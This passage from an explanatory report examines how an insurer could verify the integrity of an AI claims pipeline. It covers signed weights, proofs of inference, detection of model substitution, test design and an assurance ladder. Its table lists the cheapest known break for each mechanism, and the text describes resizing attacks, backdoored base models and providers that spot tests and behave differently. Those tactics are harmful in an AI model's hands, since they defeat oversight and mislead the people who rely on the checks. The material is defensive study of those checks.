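| | Full size | After the resize |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth paint | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120 |
| Striped mark | 150, 90, 150, 90 | 120, 120 |

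The difference between the two rows is the pattern (+30, −30), which averages to zero. Real resizing software uses more complicated weights, but it stores them as whole numbers, so patterns that cancel exactly often exist. Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations they examined and proved that their method could not produce one for the other three. Further reasoning by the model cannot distinguish such a pair, because resizing removes the difference before the model receives the input.

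Both attacks need control over individual pixels, so a sound sensor signature should prevent most of them. They remain possible with unsigned and edited pictures, which an insurer can't refuse without turning away most of its customers. Downscaling also removes detail from genuine photographs. Averaging over squares of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the contrast of a one-pixel-wide crack to a quarter of its original value. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of downscaling them, or showing users the picture that the model receives. An insurer could store that picture with the decision and show it to the adjuster.

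### Signed weights and the file that runs

The model has a similar gap. Developers sign the full-precision weights, but their signatures don't cover the third-party compressed versions that many people run. An outsider can confirm that a compressed version came from the signed weights only by repeating the compression and getting the same bytes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often the compression of a published model can be independently repeated. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for running compressed models on one's own computer, and 198 qualified. The source material was available for 148, but none recorded the build environment (the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings used for the compression), so none met the requirements for an independent repeat. The format has no field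 for this information. By comparison, over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system were reproducible in Debian's continuous tests.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files from four repositories, but could never reproduce the popular 4-bit version from the published information alone. When they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, they recreated seven of eight files on Intel-type processors and five of eight on ARM processors. A different compiler setting would make the result the same on every platform they tested, and it raised perplexity by only 0.06 per cent. Making the files reproducible is therefore mostly a matter of recording the compiler settings and compression recipes, though reproducible compression would not remove a backdoor in the original weights.

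### How coverage shrinks along the chain

A record is only useful for the whole pipeline if it survives every stage. If 95 per cent of items keep a valid record at each of five stages, and the losses are independent, the share that keeps it throughout is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Of 10,000 claims, about 2,260 would arrive with a broken chain. To keep 95 per cent of records intact over five stages, each stage would have to preserve 99 per cent.

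The losses are unlikely to be independent. A photograph sent through a messaging app may lose its record, fail the timestamp check and need re-encoding, all for the same reason. If the same 5 per cent of items failed at all five stages, 95 per cent would survive, but only 75 per cent would if each stage lost different items. The insurer can't calculate the true figure from five separate reports, but it can find it by following individual claims through the whole system.

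Dependence between checks is a bigger problem when the insurer combines them to catch fraud. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of forgeries together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but up to 10 per cent if the same forgeries fool both. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that research on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) has long recognised that diverse evidence need not be independent. For example, two depth checks that use the same sensor are not independent.

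A forger also chooses which stage to attack. If cryptographic proofs protect four stages and the fifth relies on a text comparison that misses 22 per cent of swapped models, the whole pipeline misses the same share, however strong the other four stages are.

### Rare fraud and false alarms

False alarms add up across a pipeline in much the same way, and they matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose that 10 of a million responses are false, and that a check catches all 10 but wrongly rejects one honest response in 10,000. It then raises about 100 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real is

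$$\frac{10}{10 + 999{,}990 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.09$$

The check accepts 99.99 per cent of honest responses and rejects every false one, yet only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, it could wrongly reject only about one honest response in 100,000.

An insurer can improve on this by requiring proofs only for the responses that the cheap check flags. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a long answer, proving all million responses would cost $64,000, while proving the 110 that raised an alarm would cost about $7. Such proofs would be possible only if the provider served the integer version of the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand. For continuous traffic, it describes a cheaper design called IMMACULATE, which proves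 a random sample of responses and ties the rest to a hash chain.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the official weights. If 11 in 31 services cheated, about 84 per cent of the audit's alarms would be correct, compared with only a third when 5 per cent cheated. But a statistical test identified those 11 services, so some of them may be honest.

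### The mechanisms compared

The table gives the clearest figures available for each mechanism. A blank cell means no measurement is known. The rates come from different tests, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Mechanism | Claim established | Parties trusted | Detection by type of cheating | False rejections | Overhead | Cheapest known break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing sensor | This sensor recorded these pixels | Sensor maker | | | 0.02% more data in the ETH Zurich prototype | Photograph a screen |
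| C2PA record | A named signer vouched for this file | Signers and certificate authorities | Changes to hashed bytes: practically all | | | Delete the record |
| Watermark | The picture carries a known mark | Operator of the detector | Marked pictures after the UnMarker attack: 43% at best | | | Disturb the mark until the detector misses it |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since publication | Witnesses, and the operator for the contents | Edits and deletions: all at ten tested positions | | About 27 microseconds per event | Never log the event |
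| TEE with attestation | The machine loaded approved code | Chip vendor and code reviewer | | | Under 1% to 39% on one B200 GPU | Tap the memory bus, under $1,000 |
| Text comparison in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | The answers resemble the declared model's | Supplier of the reference answers | Different base model: 78% | 8% after a small temperature change | Extra queries | Swap the model on a few requests |
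| TOPLOC fingerprint | The declared model processed this text | Verifier with the weights | Other model or prompt: all; 8-bit arithmetic: unreliable | None in the runs used to set the thresholds | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the check | Write with a cheap model, then run the declared one over the text |
| Token-DiFR | The declared model and seed chose these words | Verifier with the weights | 4-bit weights: after about 300 tokens | 1%, by choice of threshold | One pass over each checked answer | Try many seeds, if the provider picks the seed |
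| Verde | The accepted result is correct | One of two operators | Any disputed operation | | Almost four times the GPU time | Both operators collude |
| Full proof of inference | Committed weights give this output | Cryptographic assumptions | Any false output: practically all | None if the provider serves the proved model | About 90 times an 8-bit service for Sable | Commit to a hollow model |
| FlashProve-Next | Most of the computation followed the committed model | Cryptographic assumptions | One false token in 500: about 10% | None in 1.85 million blocks with the right settings | About 103 times generation | Stay below the 50% limit |
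| AFTUNE | The declared fine-tuning produced these weights | TEE vendor | Half the steps skipped: 99.3%; a tenth of the data poisoned: 35.9%, with more blocks checked | | 11 to 36% more training time | Start from a backdoored base model |
| GPU power probe | These chips were training | Inspector with the probe | Plain training: 97% accuracy; disguised: 48 to 88% | | | Train in short bursts between other work |

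The blanks are mostly in the columns for false rejections and for detection by sensors and trusted hardware, partly because a signature or an attestation has no statistical error of its own. But the systems around it do reject honest evidence, such as when a certificate expires, and nobody appears to have counted how often. The last column is more useful to an insurer than the detection rates, because most of the breaks leave the mechanism intact and exploit something it never covered.

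### Building a fair test

A detection rate means little without a list of the cheats that the testers tried. Song publishes one for inference with seven kinds:

- a smaller or older model,
- compressed weights or memory,
- skipped layers or other parts of the model,
- a shortened context,
- a different hidden prompt or a lower reasoning effort,
- draft text from a small model that the large one never checked,
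- a stored answer to an earlier request.

Song also lists the attacks that the system doesn't try to stop, so other researchers can see what the tests leave out.

Detection rates should be reported separately for each kind of cheat. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 92.5 per cent across six swaps between Qwen models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its method detected every swap when a model with half a billion parameters replaced the declared 32-billion-parameter model, but only 69 per cent when the same small model replaced a declared 14-billion-parameter model.

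The attackers in a test also have to know how the check works, as the researchers who defeated proof-of-learning did. Liu and Tsai attacked their own statistical test for tampered weights. It detected random changes to more than about 0.2 per cent of the weights, but it did not detect a targeted edit to the model's table of word representations, so they based their protocol on exact repetition. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) is more typical of proposals for whole pipelines. It doesn't claim to withstand attackers who adapt to it, and it leaves the experiments to a later paper.

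Attackers can also recognise a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. A model provider could do the same if test claims always came from one address or used the same 50 photographs, so testers should mix test claims into ordinary traffic.

Tests need many honest runs, and these should vary as much as the dishonest ones in both hardware and software. Song's target is for an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for at most one response in about a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3.1 million honest responses without a failure. Song tested 1.85 million blocks, but these are only parts of responses, so they don't show that the target is met.

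Finally, someone else should repeat the test. This can matter a lot, since the two studies of confidential GPUs found very different slowdowns. Liu and Tsai make their work easier to repeat by publishing their scoring program and a frozen list of the repositories it scored.

Test results also go out of date. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) proposes tying each result to the hashes of its inputs, the policy it tested and the setting in which the system runs. If the insurer updates its resizing library, the old accuracy result would lapse automatically. This works only if the list of dependencies is complete, and such lists are often wrong. The paper cites a study that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects.

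### Shared benchmarks

No common benchmark appears to exist for the integrity of a whole AI pipeline, and most researchers test their own method on their own data. Some parts of such a benchmark are available. The standard for testing fingerprint and face readers, ISO/IEC 30107-3, could be adapted for recapture attacks on cameras. For model substitution, Gao and colleagues have released answers collected from real providers, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* used them as an outside test. A simple text classifier separated 4-bit from 16-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model perfectly, but scored only 0.53 on the 8-billion-parameter version, where 0.5 is guessing. Without a shared set of answers, a researcher could have tested only the large model and reported a perfect score.

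A benchmark for the insurance pipeline would need to include attacks on the gaps between the mechanisms as well as on the mechanisms themselves. It could supply genuine, staged and recaptured photographs, a reference model and working software, then swap the picture after the signature check, change the price list or alter the estimate before it reaches the log. The results would show which changes each system caught and how many untouched claims it refused. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* replayed 714 public data pipelines, which suggests that realistic material for some of this is already available.

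### The assurance claim ladder

A 2026 proposal, *Toward High-Assurance AI*, addresses what all this evidence would entitle anyone to claim. It uses the term "integrity gap" for the distance between what developers claim about a system's behaviour and what outsiders can verify. Its assurance claim ladder separates three kinds of claim, which for the insurer might look like this:

| Rung | Example | Evidence needed |
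|---|---|---|
| Execution | The committed model returned £400 for this input | A proof, an attestation or a repeated run |
| Bounded property | The model's average error on 5,000 past claims is under £50 | A verified test on committed data |
| Real-world safety | The system rarely pays fraudsters or refuses honest customers | Evidence about future claims, people and the model's effects |

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. A model can have a million valid execution proofs and still always underestimate the damage. Good average performance on past claims may not last after fraudsters change their methods. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that a quantitative guarantee at the top level needs a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Nobody has a mathematical model of motor fraud that would support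 such a guarantee, so the insurer would have to rely on monitoring and complaints.

People already confuse the rungs. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware, describes a proof of inference in its glossary as containing "details such as model size and parameters". Gong and colleagues quote this description, and their hollow model is a counterexample to it.

The three rungs of the ladder need not be climbed in order, though the image can suggest otherwise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, sets out five levels of assurance and stresses that they are not a chain of dependencies. An insurer can measure its model's accuracy without any proof of execution, although the result helps a customer only if the tested model is the one in use. The claim that a camera recorded a real scene also has no obvious place on the ladder, because it concerns neither execution nor the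 model's behaviour. *Toward High-Assurance AI* acknowledges that none of the components it would combine is ready for the largest AI systems.

### One score or several

Schneier and Ottenheimer want standardised integrity metrics for certification. With a single number, customers could compare providers, contracts could set a minimum, and companies would have to measure things they now ignore. The main reason for caution is that "safe enough" tends to shrink to whatever is easiest to measure, as the security consultancy NCC Group warns in a discussion of regulation that sets goals instead of detailed rules.

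The choice of formula can also decide which system looks better. Suppose that a test measures the share of attacks stopped at each of five stages:

| | Stages 1 to 4 | Stage 5 | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 99% each | 50% | 89% | 48% | 50% |
| Pipeline B | 85% each | 85% | 85% | 44% | 85% |

Pipeline A scores higher than B on both the average and the product, but an attacker who knows both systems will succeed half the time against A's fifth stage and only 15 per cent of the time against B. The lowest stage score is therefore the best of the three measures for judging resistance to deliberate fraud. It still depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a new attack can suddenly lower it.

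Reporting separate results avoids some of these problems. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives separate verdicts on the state of the machine and the state of the action record, so that a sound machine can't compensate for a missing record. A single percentage makes sense for coverage, because the insurer can count the decisions whose records link all the way back to the sensor. It could publish that percentage alongside the cheapest attack known to work at each hand-off and the date of the last test.
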